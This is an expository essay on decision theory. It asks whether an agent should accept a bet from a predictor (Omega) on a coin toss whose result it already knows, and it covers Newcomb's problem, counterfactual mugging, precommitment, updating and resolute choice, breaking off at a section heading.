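# Should an agent accept a bet on a result it already knows? Updating and precommitment when a predictor offers the bet

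## One bet, three orders of telling, and the terms needed to judge them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person) should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring. Most of the subject concerns choices whose outcomes are still open, such as whether to buy insurance, which treatment to try, or whether to bet on a coin still in the air. A narrower question is whether an agent should accept a bet on a result it already knows. Ordinarily nobody would offer such a bet or take the losing side. The question becomes hard when whoever offers the bet can foresee the agent's answer, because the agent's readiness to pay after losing may then affect what it would have received after winning.

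In November 2012, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and decision theory, presented the problem in three short dialogues. All three concern the same bet on a fair coin, in which the agent receives $1,000 on tails and pays $100 on heads. Omega, an imaginary predictor that never lies and foresees people's choices very reliably, tosses the coin and offers the bet.

In the offer-first dialogue, Omega asks whether the agent would take the bet, and the agent agrees. Omega then reports that it has tossed the coin and that the coin came up heads. The agent grumbles and hands over $100.

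In the result-first dialogue, Omega first tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin and got heads. It then asks whether the agent would accept a bet on that toss that pays the agent $1,000 if the coin came up tails and costs the agent $100 if it came up heads. The agent declines at once.

In the last dialogue, Omega announces that the coin came up heads and at the same time offers the agent a bet on it. The agent would get $1,000 for tails, but only if it agrees to pay $100 for heads. The contributor left the agent's reply blank.

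In the first case, the agent doesn't know the result, and accepting is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = +$450. In the second, it knows that the coin landed heads, so accepting is worth −$100 and declining is worth nothing. If p is the probability of tails, the bet is worth $1,100 × p − $100, which is positive whenever p is above one in eleven. An agent should therefore accept even for a coin that lands tails one time in ten. Declining is better only when the agent is nearly sure of heads, and it is certain of heads once Omega tells it the result.

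The contributor expected neither answer to be controversial, and defended the refusal by arguing that an agent that accepted the bet after hearing "heads" would have no reason to reject any other losing bet on a fact it already knew.

That reason seems to carry over to the one-sentence dialogue, where the agent also hears "heads" before it answers, and saying yes costs it $100 and brings in nothing. But the promise of $1,000 now goes only to an agent that agrees to pay on heads, and Omega can tell in advance which agents would agree. Suppose that Omega would have kept its side of the bargain after tails. Then, before the toss, an agent that would agree has an equal chance of gaining $1,000 or losing $100, which is again worth +$450 on average, while an agent that would refuse gets nothing either way. The same agent, valuing money in the same way, therefore calculates the value of agreeing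 as +$450 before the toss and −$100 after hearing "heads". To the contributor, it seemed right that an agent should act as it would have bound itself to act, but it also seemed wrong to throw away information.

### The working vocabulary

Both sums calculate expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome to the agent by its probability and adding the products. *Newcomb's problem*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, illustrates the rule with a bet that wins $5 if a coin lands heads and loses $3 if it lands tails. Taking the bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $3 = $1, and declining it has an expected utility of $0, so a person who cares only about the money should take it.

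The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to measure utility through preferences among lotteries, without assuming that utility is money. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a certain holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility for that person is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Letting dollars stand for utility makes Omega's bets simpler to analyze and introduces little error at stakes of $100 and $1,000.

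A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent holds before it learns some particular thing. A commuter whose train runs late on one morning in five starts the day with a prior of 0.2 that it will be late today. Updating, or conditioning, replaces that figure when she learns something relevant. The rule divides the probability of the two things together by the probability of the thing learned:

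P(late given snow) = P(late and snow) / P(snow)

If snow falls on 10% of mornings, and 8% of mornings have both snow and a late train, then seeing snow should raise her probability of a late train from 0.2 to 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8. The same rule applies to the result-first dialogue. The agent's prior for tails is 0.5. An honest Omega never announces heads after a toss of tails, so the probability of tails together with that announcement is zero, and so is the probability of tails given the announcement.

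An agent can also choose a policy, a rule that fixes in advance what it will do for each thing it might learn. A cyclist has a policy if she decides on Sunday to ride to work on dry mornings and take the bus on wet ones. She has to judge it by her prior, since she does not yet know the week's weather. For Omega's coin, a policy's value before the toss is the expected utility of following it, computed with even odds on heads and tails. On most days the cyclist's policy and her judgement that morning pick the same means of transport, so she can use either. The one-sentence dialogue is hard because the policy chosen in advance and the judgement made once the result is known seem to disagree.

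Precommitment, or binding, is an act that settles one's later choice in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who means to save for retirement but would rather spend the money whenever a chance to save comes close. She can sign up for automatic deposits, with a penalty for withdrawals and a month's notice for leaving the scheme. Strictly, this only makes it harder to give in, whereas Odysseus made it impossible by having his crew tie him to the mast before the ship came within earshot of the Sirens.

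In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Nesov describes a related puzzle in which Omega asks the agent for $100 after a coin toss has already gone against the agent. He suggests that the agent arrange a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refuses Omega the $100. Such a contract needs advance notice, which the agent in the one-sentence dialogue doesn't have, because the coin has landed before Omega speaks. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* similarly objected that Omega's game rewards a commitment made before the toss, but Omega asks for one after it, and the agent should not use one calculation for both. Another reader replied, in effect, that a rational agent doesn't need the contract, because what it would do in a situation and what it would like to have bound itself to do there should be the same question. Much of the dispute over the one-sentence dialogue is already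 present in that exchange.

The two readers disagree about how to secure dynamic consistency and whether it is worth what it requires here. An agent is dynamically consistent when the plan it judged best in advance is still the plan it judges best when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose someone books a dental appointment on Monday for Friday. If on Friday she thinks it better to stay at home, though she has learned nothing new that bears on the decision, she is dynamically inconsistent. A consistent agent's plan can still depend on what happens, so a cyclist who planned to take the bus if it rained is following her plan when she takes the bus in the rain.

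Familiar failures of consistency come from a change in what the agent wants. The Sirens' song changes Odysseus's preferences, and the nearness of a small pleasure changes the saver's. The agent that meets Omega wants money just as much after the toss as before. Only its information has changed, and it has updated by the ordinary rule. If it abandons a plan it would have made beforehand, weakness of will is not the explanation, and it is much less obvious than in the saver's case that anything has gone wrong.

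### Omega and Newcomb's problem

LessWrong's half-joking entry on the predictor, *omega troll*, collects what writers by convention assume about it. Omega has no known error in hundreds of predictions of human behaviour. It has always described its experiments truthfully and never left out an important feature. It meets each person only once. It uses neither time travel nor mind control, and its models of people have no experiences of their own, so an agent in an experiment can be sure it is the real person and not one of the models. *My Fundamental Question About Omega* (2010) reduces Omega to a perfect predictor that bears the agent no malice and does not lie. The dialogues of 2012 add that Omega's honesty and reliability are common knowledge: the agent knows of them, Omega knows that the agent knows, and so on.

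These assumptions remove incidental reasons for paying or refusing, so that any remaining disagreement concerns the principle of choice. Suppose the agent in the result-first dialogue thought there was one chance in ten that Omega had misreported the coin. Accepting would then be worth 0.1 × $1,000 − 0.9 × $100 = +$10, and the seemingly obvious refusal would be a mistake. Reliable foresight matters in the one-sentence dialogue because a payment after tails depends on what the agent would have said about heads. The single meeting matters because an agent that expected to see Omega again might pay just to protect its reputation.

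The best-known problem involving such a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects. It takes both boxes, because its choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever is there. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act whose performance would be the best news. If the predictor is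 right 99% of the time, it takes only the opaque box, because the expected utility of doing so is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while that of taking both is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), where Omega is the predictor, Yudkowsky points out that people who take one box go home with a million dollars, and that Omega pays them for their choice, however they reach it. Defenders of CDT answer that the set-up rewards irrational people. They can also point to cases where acting to get good news is plainly foolish. The Notre Dame notes on *Newcomb's problem* describe a person who fears a disease that nearly always causes weight loss, and who therefore eats as much as possible. Weight gain would be evidence of health, but overeating does nothing to prevent the disease.

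LessWrong's entry *perfect predictor* records the objection that no such predictor could exist, along with one common response, which is to restate the problems for computer programs that can read one another's source code. Newcomb's problem also doesn't need a perfect predictor. If the predictor is right with probability q whichever way the agent chooses, one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and both are worth $1,000,000 × (1 − q) + $1,000, and the two are equal at q = 0.5005. The discussion under *Is Omega Impossible?* gives the same figure, 50.05%, and sensibly cautions that how the predictor gets its answers matters as well as how often it is right. A predictor that asked people what they would do and believed them might well beat chance, but an agent could then say one thing and do the other.

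The two camps agree more about precommitment than their advice suggests. Yudkowsky notes that causal theorists would also bind themselves to take one box if they could do so before Omega examined them, because the binding would cause Omega to fill the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but still irrational to take only one when the moment comes. The one-sentence dialogue is harder for both theories than Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, the agent does not know what is in the opaque box, so its choice can still be evidence about whether the million dollars is there. Once an agent has heard "heads" and updated on it, paying $100 can neither cause the coin to have landed tails nor provide evidence that it did.

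## 1954–2010: why planning ahead and updating usually agree, and what agents do when they do not

In the one-sentence dialogue, agreeing to pay is worth +$450 before the toss and −$100 once the agent has heard "heads". In most decisions, though, an agent that works out a complete policy in advance does exactly what it would have done by waiting for the information, updating on it and picking the best remaining act. A short derivation shows why the two methods usually agree and which assumption must fail for them to differ.

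### The best policy is usually to update and then choose

Suppose that an agent will learn exactly one of several pieces of information and will then pick an act. Let E stand for a piece of information, s for a state of the world and π for a policy, so that π(E) is the act the agent takes under that policy if it learns E. Suppose also that each payoff depends only on the state and on the act the agent takes after the information it actually receives. That payoff is u(π(E), s), and the value of the policy before the agent learns anything is

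V(π) = Σ over E of P(E) × [Σ over s of P(s given E) × u(π(E), s)]

The sum in brackets is the expected utility of π(E) for an agent that has updated on E, so the formula shortens to

V(π) = Σ over E of P(E) × EU(π(E) given E)

Each piece of information E that the agent could learn contributes one term to this sum, and the act planned for E appears only in that term. The agent can therefore maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately, which means planning, for each E, the act with the highest expected utility given E. An agent that waits until it learns E and then updates will pick the same act or one equally good.

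In the commuter example, snow falls on 10% of mornings, and the train is late on 80% of snowy mornings and 20% of mornings overall, so it is late on about 13% of clear mornings. The commuter values a punctual train at 10, a late train at 0, and a taxi at 6 in any weather. On a clear morning the train is worth about 8.7, so she should take it. In snow it is worth only 2, so she should call a taxi. If she plans on Sunday instead, she reaches the same policy, because it is the best of the four available. Taking the train on clear mornings and a taxi in snow is worth 0.9 × 8.67 + 0.1 × 6, or about 8.4, while always taking the train is worth 8, always taking a taxi is worth 6, and taking a taxi on clear mornings but the train in snow is worth 5.6.

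The crucial assumption, which decision theorists call separability, is that what the agent would do after one piece of information makes no difference to its payoff after another. The assumption would fail in the commuter's problem if the taxi firm sent cars on snowy mornings only to people who also used it on clear ones. She could then no longer decide what to do on a clear morning without considering snowy ones, because taking the train would leave her without a taxi the next time it snowed.

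Separability comes from the sure-thing principle, which Leonard Savage made part of the foundation of his theory of expected utility in 1954. In Savage's example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property and wonders how much the coming presidential election matters. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing. More generally, if two plans lead to the same results whenever an event E is false, an agent's preference between them should depend only on their results when E is true. The agent can then decide what to do after E without considering the rest of the plan, provided that changing the act planned for E does not affect the results when E is false. Omega's offer does not meet that condition, because the $1,000 after tails goes only to an agent that would pay after heads.

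### Why free information normally helps

In 1931 the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson asked why people prefer probabilities that take more evidence into account. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes her example of a playing card drawn from a full pack and laid face down. The probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. Someone then notices a mark on its back, and only one in five of the marked cards is a court card, so the probability becomes 1/5. Each figure is correct given its evidence, but anyone betting on the card would rather use the second.

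I. J. Good gave the best-known justification for this preference in a three-page note of 1967. An agent can either choose an act now or first make a free observation and then choose. If it chooses now, it must take one act whatever the observation would have revealed, and the best it can expect is

the maximum over acts a of Σ over E of P(E) × EU(a given E)

If it looks first, it can choose a different act for each result, and it can expect

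Σ over E of P(E) × the maximum over acts a of EU(a given E)

The second quantity can't be smaller than the first. The act that was best overall is still available after each result, and the agent will replace it only with a better one. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing between one tax regime for the whole country and the best regime for each state. If each state gets the regime that maximizes its total income, national income is at least as high as under any uniform regime. Looking is strictly better whenever no single act would be best after every possible result. For the commuter, a glance out of the window raises the value of the morning from 8 to 8.4.

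Others proved similar results before Good. Torsell credits Savage with an independent proof in 1954 and finds a close forerunner of Good's argument in Hosiasson's paper. Frank Ramsey's note *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), which Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986, contains an even earlier proof, since Ramsey died in 1930.

The theorem seems to be about gathering new evidence, whereas an agent facing Omega has to decide what to do with evidence it already has. According to Torsell, Good proposed treating existing evidence as a record, so that consulting the record is a free observation and the same proof applies. This lends some support to the LessWrong contributor's feeling that it is wrong to throw information away. Ordinarily, an agent that ignores what it knows can expect to do no better than one that uses it, and will often do worse.

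Ahmed and Salow explain two conditions on this guarantee. The observation must be "free" of every cost the agent cares about, including time and lost opportunities, and it must not affect the events on which the agent's success depends. Even then, the benefit is only expected, since even a good racing tip can be wrong. Some of Good's other assumptions matter less. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to observations that shift an agent's probabilities without making it certain of anything.

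Ahmed and Salow also argue that the theorem can fail without a predictor. In one example, an unmarked clock has a single hand that is equally likely to point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A person who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one place on either side. If the hand is at 53, the glance rules out everything except 52, 53 and 54, so her probability for an even number rises to two thirds. Someone offers her two bets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the number is odd and the other paying $1 if it is even. If she doesn't look, each bet has an expected value of −10 cents, so she should decline both. If she looks, she will buy the bet on "even" when the number is odd and the bet on "odd" when it is even, so she will lose 60 cents every time. She knows this in advance and would do better not to look.

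Ahmed and Salow's clock example depends on a disputed view of perception, on which one can have evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. If the observer could tell that her evidence was "52, 53 or 54", she could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge the dispute but reply that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on settling it. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, likewise regards Good's conclusion as clearly false as a general claim. The clock is a problem for Good's theorem because the evidence from neighbouring positions overlaps, so there is no set of mutually exclusive pieces of information to sum over. This problem doesn't arise with Omega, which announces either "heads" or "tails", because an agent can easily tell these apart.

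### A sure loss for agents that plan to update differently

Good also assumes that the agent will update by conditioning. In 1973, Paul Teller published David Lewis's Dutch book argument for updating this way. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together lose money whatever happens.

Suppose an agent gives E a probability of 1/2 and gives A a probability of 0.6 given E, but plans to lower its probability for A to 0.4 if it learns E. A bookmaker who knows this plan sells the agent, for 60 cents, a bet that pays $1 if A is true. The bookmaker will refund the 60 cents if E is false. The agent regards the price as fair because 0.6 is its probability for A given E. The agent also takes an even bet of 10 cents that E is true. If E is true, the bookmaker offers to buy back the bet on A for 40 cents, and the agent regards that as fair too, because its probability for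 A is now 0.4.

| Trade | Agent's gain if E is true | Agent's gain if E is false |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the bet on A | −60 cents | 0 (refund) |
| Sells the bet on A back | +40 cents | no sale |
| Bets on E at even odds | +10 cents | −10 cents |
| Total | −10 cents | −10 cents |

The sure loss is the gap between the two probabilities for A multiplied by the probability of E, here 0.2 × 0.5. An agent that planned to raise its probability for A to 0.8 would lose the same amount. The bookmaker would buy the bet on A from it for 60 cents and, if E turned out to be true, sell it back for 80. The bet on E would stay the same. An agent that planned to stay at 0.6 would buy and sell the bet on A at the same price, so the bookmaker would make no profit on it.

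This is a good argument against planning to update in any way other than by conditioning. The agent can see the whole package of trades before it learns anything, and by its own prior the package is a loss that it could avoid by planning to condition. But the bookmaker has to know the plan to choose a side at the start. An agent that has no settled plan and ends up with a probability of 0.4 after learning E may have made a mistake, but nobody without extra information could have arranged in advance to exploit it this way.

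The argument also does not establish that an agent should carry out its plan when the time comes. Once E is true and the agent's probability for A is 0.4, it should regard selling the bet for 40 cents as fair, and the 60 cents it paid earlier are gone. Showing that its probability should now be 0.6 would require the further premise that later choices should follow earlier plans, which the readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* disagreed about. The argument also concerns the prices at which an agent will bet, and hence its degrees of belief. An agent could be certain that the coin landed heads, refuse every ordinary bet on tails, and still hand Omega $100 because it followed a policy of paying. Whether such a policy is rational is a separate question from what the agent should believe about the coin.

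### When early news hurts everybody

Good's theorem concerns a single agent. In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that free and accurate news can make several agents worse off when they all hear it at once.

Suppose a fair toss will decide which of two farmers harvests 100 sacks of grain and which harvests nothing. Both dislike risk, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks he gets. Without an agreement, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If they agree before the toss to divide the grain equally, each is certain to get 50 sacks, which gives a utility of about 7.07. But if somebody announces the result before they sign, the farmer who knows he will harvest 100 sacks has no reason to give half of them away, so the agreement falls through. Judged beforehand, the announcement is as bad for each farmer as a drop from 50 certain sacks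 to 25.

This doesn't contradict Good, because the announcement takes away one of the options. The unlucky farmer would still like to share, but no longer has a partner. Announcing the result harms a farmer, but learning it in secret while the other was still willing to sign would help him. He would sign only if he had lost, and his expected utility would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.07, or about 8.54.

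The example also resembles the one-sentence dialogue. Before the toss, each farmer would gladly sign a contract under which the winner gives up 50 sacks. After the toss, the winner would rather keep them. If a court enforces the contract, he must hand them over. Otherwise, the plan he judged best in advance requires him to do something he now has every selfish reason not to do, and the other farmer may well have anticipated this.

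### Three ways to treat a plan that one's later self will reject

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the standard example of such a plan. A traveller's car breaks down at midnight in the desert, and the only other driver nearby stops. The traveller has no money on him but promises a large reward once he gets home. He can't lie convincingly, so if he would keep his money once he was safe, the driver will notice and leave him there.

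Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, lists the conditions the story must meet for the problem to arise. The traveller cares only about getting home and keeping his money, so neither gratitude nor a liking for keeping promises will make him pay. He can't bind himself in the desert, he can't change the choice he will face at home, and the driver can't impose a penalty as large as the reward. Greene sets the reward at $1,000, values the rescue at $1,000,000, and supposes that the traveller has a 90% chance of rescue if he would pay and a 10% chance if he would not. The expected value is 0.9 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $899,100 for a traveller who would pay and 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000 for one who would refuse. But once the traveller is home, paying only loses him $1,000.

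In Parfit's story, the traveller's face reveals his beliefs. David Gauthier told a similar story about farmers who could help each other with the harvest and who are aware of each other's dispositions, and John Broome told one about a shepherd whose intentions a wolf can predict. Greene argues, I think convincingly, that what matters in all these cases is how well somebody can predict what the agent will do. A sincere belief or intention is of no use to the driver if the traveller will abandon it when he gets home.

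In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire pays a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the following afternoon. Someone who could form the intention and then drop it after midnight would get the money without drinking anything. The driver wants the $1,000 itself, so an intention to pay that is later dropped would not satisfy him.

Writers on planning usually distinguish three ways of dealing with a later self who will want to depart from the plan. The economist Robert Strotz discussed two of them in 1955, in work on consumers who plan to save but keep abandoning their plans because they prefer to spend now.

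A naive chooser picks whatever plan looks best at the moment and assumes that he will carry it out. In the desert he plans to promise the reward, get home and pay. Once home, he would reconsider, see that paying brings him nothing, and keep the money. His promise may be sincere, but the driver can predict him better than he predicts himself, and will most likely leave without him.

A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the last decision. He predicts that he will keep the money once he is home, and treats this as fixed when he decides what to do in the desert. He therefore cannot choose the plan "get home and pay", however attractive it looks. Strotz thought that a person who sees such a conflict coming can either bind himself or choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. For the traveller, a way of binding himself to pay would be worth up to $799,100, the difference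 between his two expected values. Without one, he can only accept a 10% chance of rescue, so he fares no better than the naive chooser even though he is consistent and has no illusions about what he will do.

Edward McClennen defended the remaining approach, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser works out which plan is best from his current position, resolves to follow it, and later treats that resolution as settling what to do. The traveller resolves in the desert to pay, and he pays when he gets home. Unlike someone who has bound himself, he is still free to keep the money. Since the driver can predict that he will pay, the traveller has a 90% chance of getting home.

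Resolute choice is attractive because a person who follows it can expect to end up with far more. The objection is that a resolution is not by itself a reason to act. Once the traveller is home with the money in his hand, nothing he does can undo the rescue. Gauthier described returning a neighbour's help with the harvest, once one has received it, as "now a pure cost to me". A defender of McClennen can answer that a person who reasons this way would probably still be in the desert. That is true, but the traveller already knows he is not in the desert, so it doesn't obviously give him a reason to pay. The two sides disagree about whether to judge his act by what it achieves now or by what the plan containing it was worth when he adopted it.

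Unlike Strotz's consumers, the traveller and the agent that meets Omega want the same things throughout, so the usual reasons for siding with an earlier self against a tempted later one don't apply to them.

Greene also finds a gap in resolute choice, which works only for someone who has had a chance to resolve. If the traveller didn't learn about the prediction until after it was made, he would have made no resolution, and McClennen's theory would let him keep the money. An agent in the one-sentence dialogue is in the same position, because it also gets no advance notice. McClennen mentioned the possibility of appealing to what an agent *would* have resolved if it had thought about the matter earlier, but only in a footnote, and he didn't develop it.

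### Is being unable to bind oneself an excuse?

If the sophisticated traveller stays in the desert, one can blame his principle of choice or his circumstances. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame the circumstances in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003; published in *Mind* in 2004). Their main example has no predictor.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another, faster and faster, so that the offers end in finite time. Eve likes apple, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. The version in Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) values the pieces at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion at −10. Whatever Eve does with the other pieces, taking the first gives her a little more apple and doesn't affect whether she takes infinitely many. If she is sure that her choice won't influence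 her later ones, she should take it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and finishes with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing every piece would have left her with 0, and stopping after a hundred would have left her with almost 1.

If Eve can bind herself, she can commit to taking a large finite number of pieces and stay in the Garden. Without that ability, planning to stop after a million pieces won't help her, because one more will still look like an improvement when she gets there. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an Eve who can't bind herself, and who believes that her present choices don't influence her later ones, is rationally required to get herself expelled.

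To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece and caring only about her welfare. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others recommend, so he should recommend taking piece 37. No adviser makes a mistake, but their combined advice ruins her. Arntzenius and colleagues think the same holds for one person at different times, because people face decisions one by one and a series of choices can't be criticized if each was rational. They write that such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

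One can say the same about the traveller in the desert. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, has some sympathy with the idea that an ideally rational agent would need a capacity for binding. He adds that a person who uses this capacity makes no decision when the time comes, but acts like an automaton carrying out an earlier plan. On this view, the traveller might rationally make sure in advance that he will pay, but he could never rationally *decide* to pay once he is home.

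Greene doubts that the inability to bind explains the loss. Travellers charming enough to persuade any driver to take them home would also do well, but it would be odd to conclude that everyone else is left in the desert as a punishment for lacking charm. The driver isn't punishing rationality either, since he will take a traveller who will pay for foolish reasons and leave one who will foolishly refuse to pay. He leaves a traveller because of what that traveller will do at home, which follows from the traveller's principle of choice.

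Meacham's reply is more general. He draws on Arntzenius and colleagues for what he calls the Binding Principle, which says that if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents unable to bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. He then distinguishes two senses of being able to bind oneself. An agent might have additional acts available, each of which leads straight to the outcome of some plan, or it might have enough willpower to carry out whatever plan it has made. Only the additional acts can help an agent that always follows standard decision theory, because using willpower to carry out a plan that conflicts with the theory would mean no longer following it.

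But if binding means having additional acts, Meacham argues, then an agent that can bind itself faces a different decision problem. Even if Eve would be fine in that problem, the advice she gets in this one is no better. He compares the appeal to binding with an old defence of causal decision theory. In the story it addresses, a man must flee to Damascus or Aleppo, knowing that Death has predicted where he will go. Whichever city he settles on, he has reason to prefer the other. Some defenders answered that he could toss a coin that Death couldn't predict. Meacham replies that the man would be better off with such a coin, but he would also be better off if he were omniscient, and we don't excuse a theory's bad advice to people who aren't.

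There is a sensible idea close to the Binding Principle. If no theory whatever could keep an agent out of trouble without binding, it would be unfair to blame a particular theory for failing to do so. Meacham accepts this, and therefore sets out to produce a theory that does keep such agents out of trouble. He calls it cohesive decision theory. Let a comprehensive strategy be a rule that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, and rate each strategy by

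CoEU(strategy) = Σ over worlds w of ic(w : strategy) × iu(w)

Here ic stands for the agent's initial probabilities and iu for its initial utilities. The colon in ic(w : strategy) can be read evidentially, as the probability of w given that the agent follows the strategy, or causally. The agent should perform the act that the highest-rated strategy assigns to its present situation. In effect, it does what it would have bound itself to do at the outset, even if it never bound itself or made a plan. The traveller pays when he gets home, because strategies that include paying give him a 90% chance of getting there. Eve is at least permitted to stop while she is still in the Garden.

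Meacham's 2009 draft of *Binding and Its Consequences* connects this with a test from Skyrms that is close to dynamic consistency. A decision rule passes the test, and is called self-recommending, if the way an agent following it behaves is among the strategies the rule ranks highest. Meacham sets aside agents that expect to update badly, change what they value or break the rule, since nobody should expect any rule to pass in those cases. Even with those agents excluded, causal decision theory fails the test in the Satan's apple problem, and evidential decision theory fails it in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can see into both boxes.

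A natural objection to the cohesive theory is that it seems perverse to act on probabilities one no longer holds. Meacham replies first that the theory does take new information into account, because a strategy can assign different acts to an agent depending on what it has learned. He also replies that anyone who insists an agent must do what is best by its present probabilities is assuming standard decision theory, which is the theory in question. The second reply seems right to me, but it shows only that the objection is not decisive. It doesn't give the traveller a reason to care about his earlier perspective. For that, Meacham relies on how well the theory's advice fits our judgements about cases.

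Some of the cohesive theory's advice fits them badly. Meacham mentions an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that if she goes she will probably drink. Her best possible strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go. Strotz's sophisticated chooser would stay at home.

Schwarz raises a different difficulty for adopting such a policy for its benefits. Suppose a demon leaves a million dollars for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and nothing for people who would take only one. People who had made themselves one-boxers would now get $1,000, while the others would get $1,001,000. An agent can't tell which disposition will serve it better without knowing which predictor it is more likely to meet. A reader of Schwarz's post objected that people constantly reward others for being trustworthy, whereas demons of this kind are rare.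 Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity and reputation, so keeping their promises may already be rational under an ordinary theory. Neither consideration helps Parfit's traveller, who by stipulation cares only about his safety and his $1,000.

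## 2007–2010: an offer made after the coin has landed, and the proposal to choose policies

Parfit's traveller has already been rescued when he must decide whether to pay. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported a case in which the person who pays has received nothing and never will. He had heard it from Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. A reader later quoted Easwaran's report under Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging* as an earlier version of the same puzzle.

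In von Korff's ancient Greece, anyone who walks the roads meets either a beggar or a god each day. A traveller who meets a beggar can give him a penny or keep it. A god gives a gold coin, but only to a traveller who would have given the penny if he had met a beggar that day. If a gold coin is worth 1,000 pennies and gods are as common as beggars, a traveller who gives to beggars gains an average of 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1 = 499.5 pennies a day, while one who never gives gains nothing. Giving is the better habit as long as more than one meeting in 1,001 is with a god. Yet a selfish traveller who has met a beggar will not meet a god that day, so he gains nothing by giving the penny.

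Von Korff came to the case from Newcomb's problem. He wanted a rule under which an agent would take one box there but could still smoke in the "smoking lesion" story. In that story, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, so smoking is a sign of cancer but does no harm. Von Korff's rule was to plan all one's future decisions to maximize expected utility as judged now, and then stick to the plan. Easwaran found the rule's advice about beggars very odd, because the traveller gives up a penny in the actual world for the sake of a counterpart who met a god. He granted that giving the penny seems to be the best plan overall for someone who doesn't yet know whom he will meet.

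The daily meetings make giving look more sensible than it would otherwise. If the gods judge travellers by their habits, even a selfish traveller has a reason to give today, because giving helps maintain the habit that earns gold tomorrow. But he has no such reason at the last meeting of his life. If he can foresee that he will keep his penny then, whatever he did before, he has no habit to protect at the meeting before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting, back to the present one. A cleaner test of von Korff's rule would use a single meeting.

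### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov supplied one in March 2009. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin, that the coin came up tails, and that it would therefore like $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 after tails. (Tails is the losing side here, whereas in the dialogues of 2012 it is heads.)

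Nesov removes the ordinary reasons to pay. The agent's answer affects nothing else, and the agent will never see Omega again. The agent first learned of the game after the coin had landed, so it could not have signed a contract beforehand. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a random event can have each of its possible results in some branch of reality, so an agent might pay to benefit a version of itself that saw heads. To rule this out, Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in the overwhelming majority of branches.

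Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth $0. After the agent hears "tails", paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0. The one-sentence dialogue has the same structure with a smaller prize.

Omega does not have to be perfect. Suppose that it predicts correctly with probability p, whichever way the agent would act. An agent that would pay collects the prize on heads whenever Omega gets it right. An agent that would refuse collects the prize only when Omega mistakes it for a payer. The two policies are therefore worth

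V(pay) = 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × p × $10,000

V(refuse) = 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × (1 − p) × $10,000

Paying has the higher expected value when 5,000 × (2p − 1) exceeds 50, so p must exceed 0.505. In general, the threshold is one half plus half the ratio of the payment to the prize. With the $1,000 prize of the 2012 dialogue, Omega would have to be right more than 55% of the time.

Omega's overall success rate can be misleading, though. If nine people in ten would refuse to pay, an Omega that predicted refusal for everyone would be right 90% of the time, but it would never give anyone the prize, so nobody would gain by being a payer. The relevant measure is how much more likely Omega is to predict payment from an agent that would pay than from one that would refuse. With Nesov's payoffs, a gap of more than one percentage point is enough to make paying the better policy.

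### The first objections

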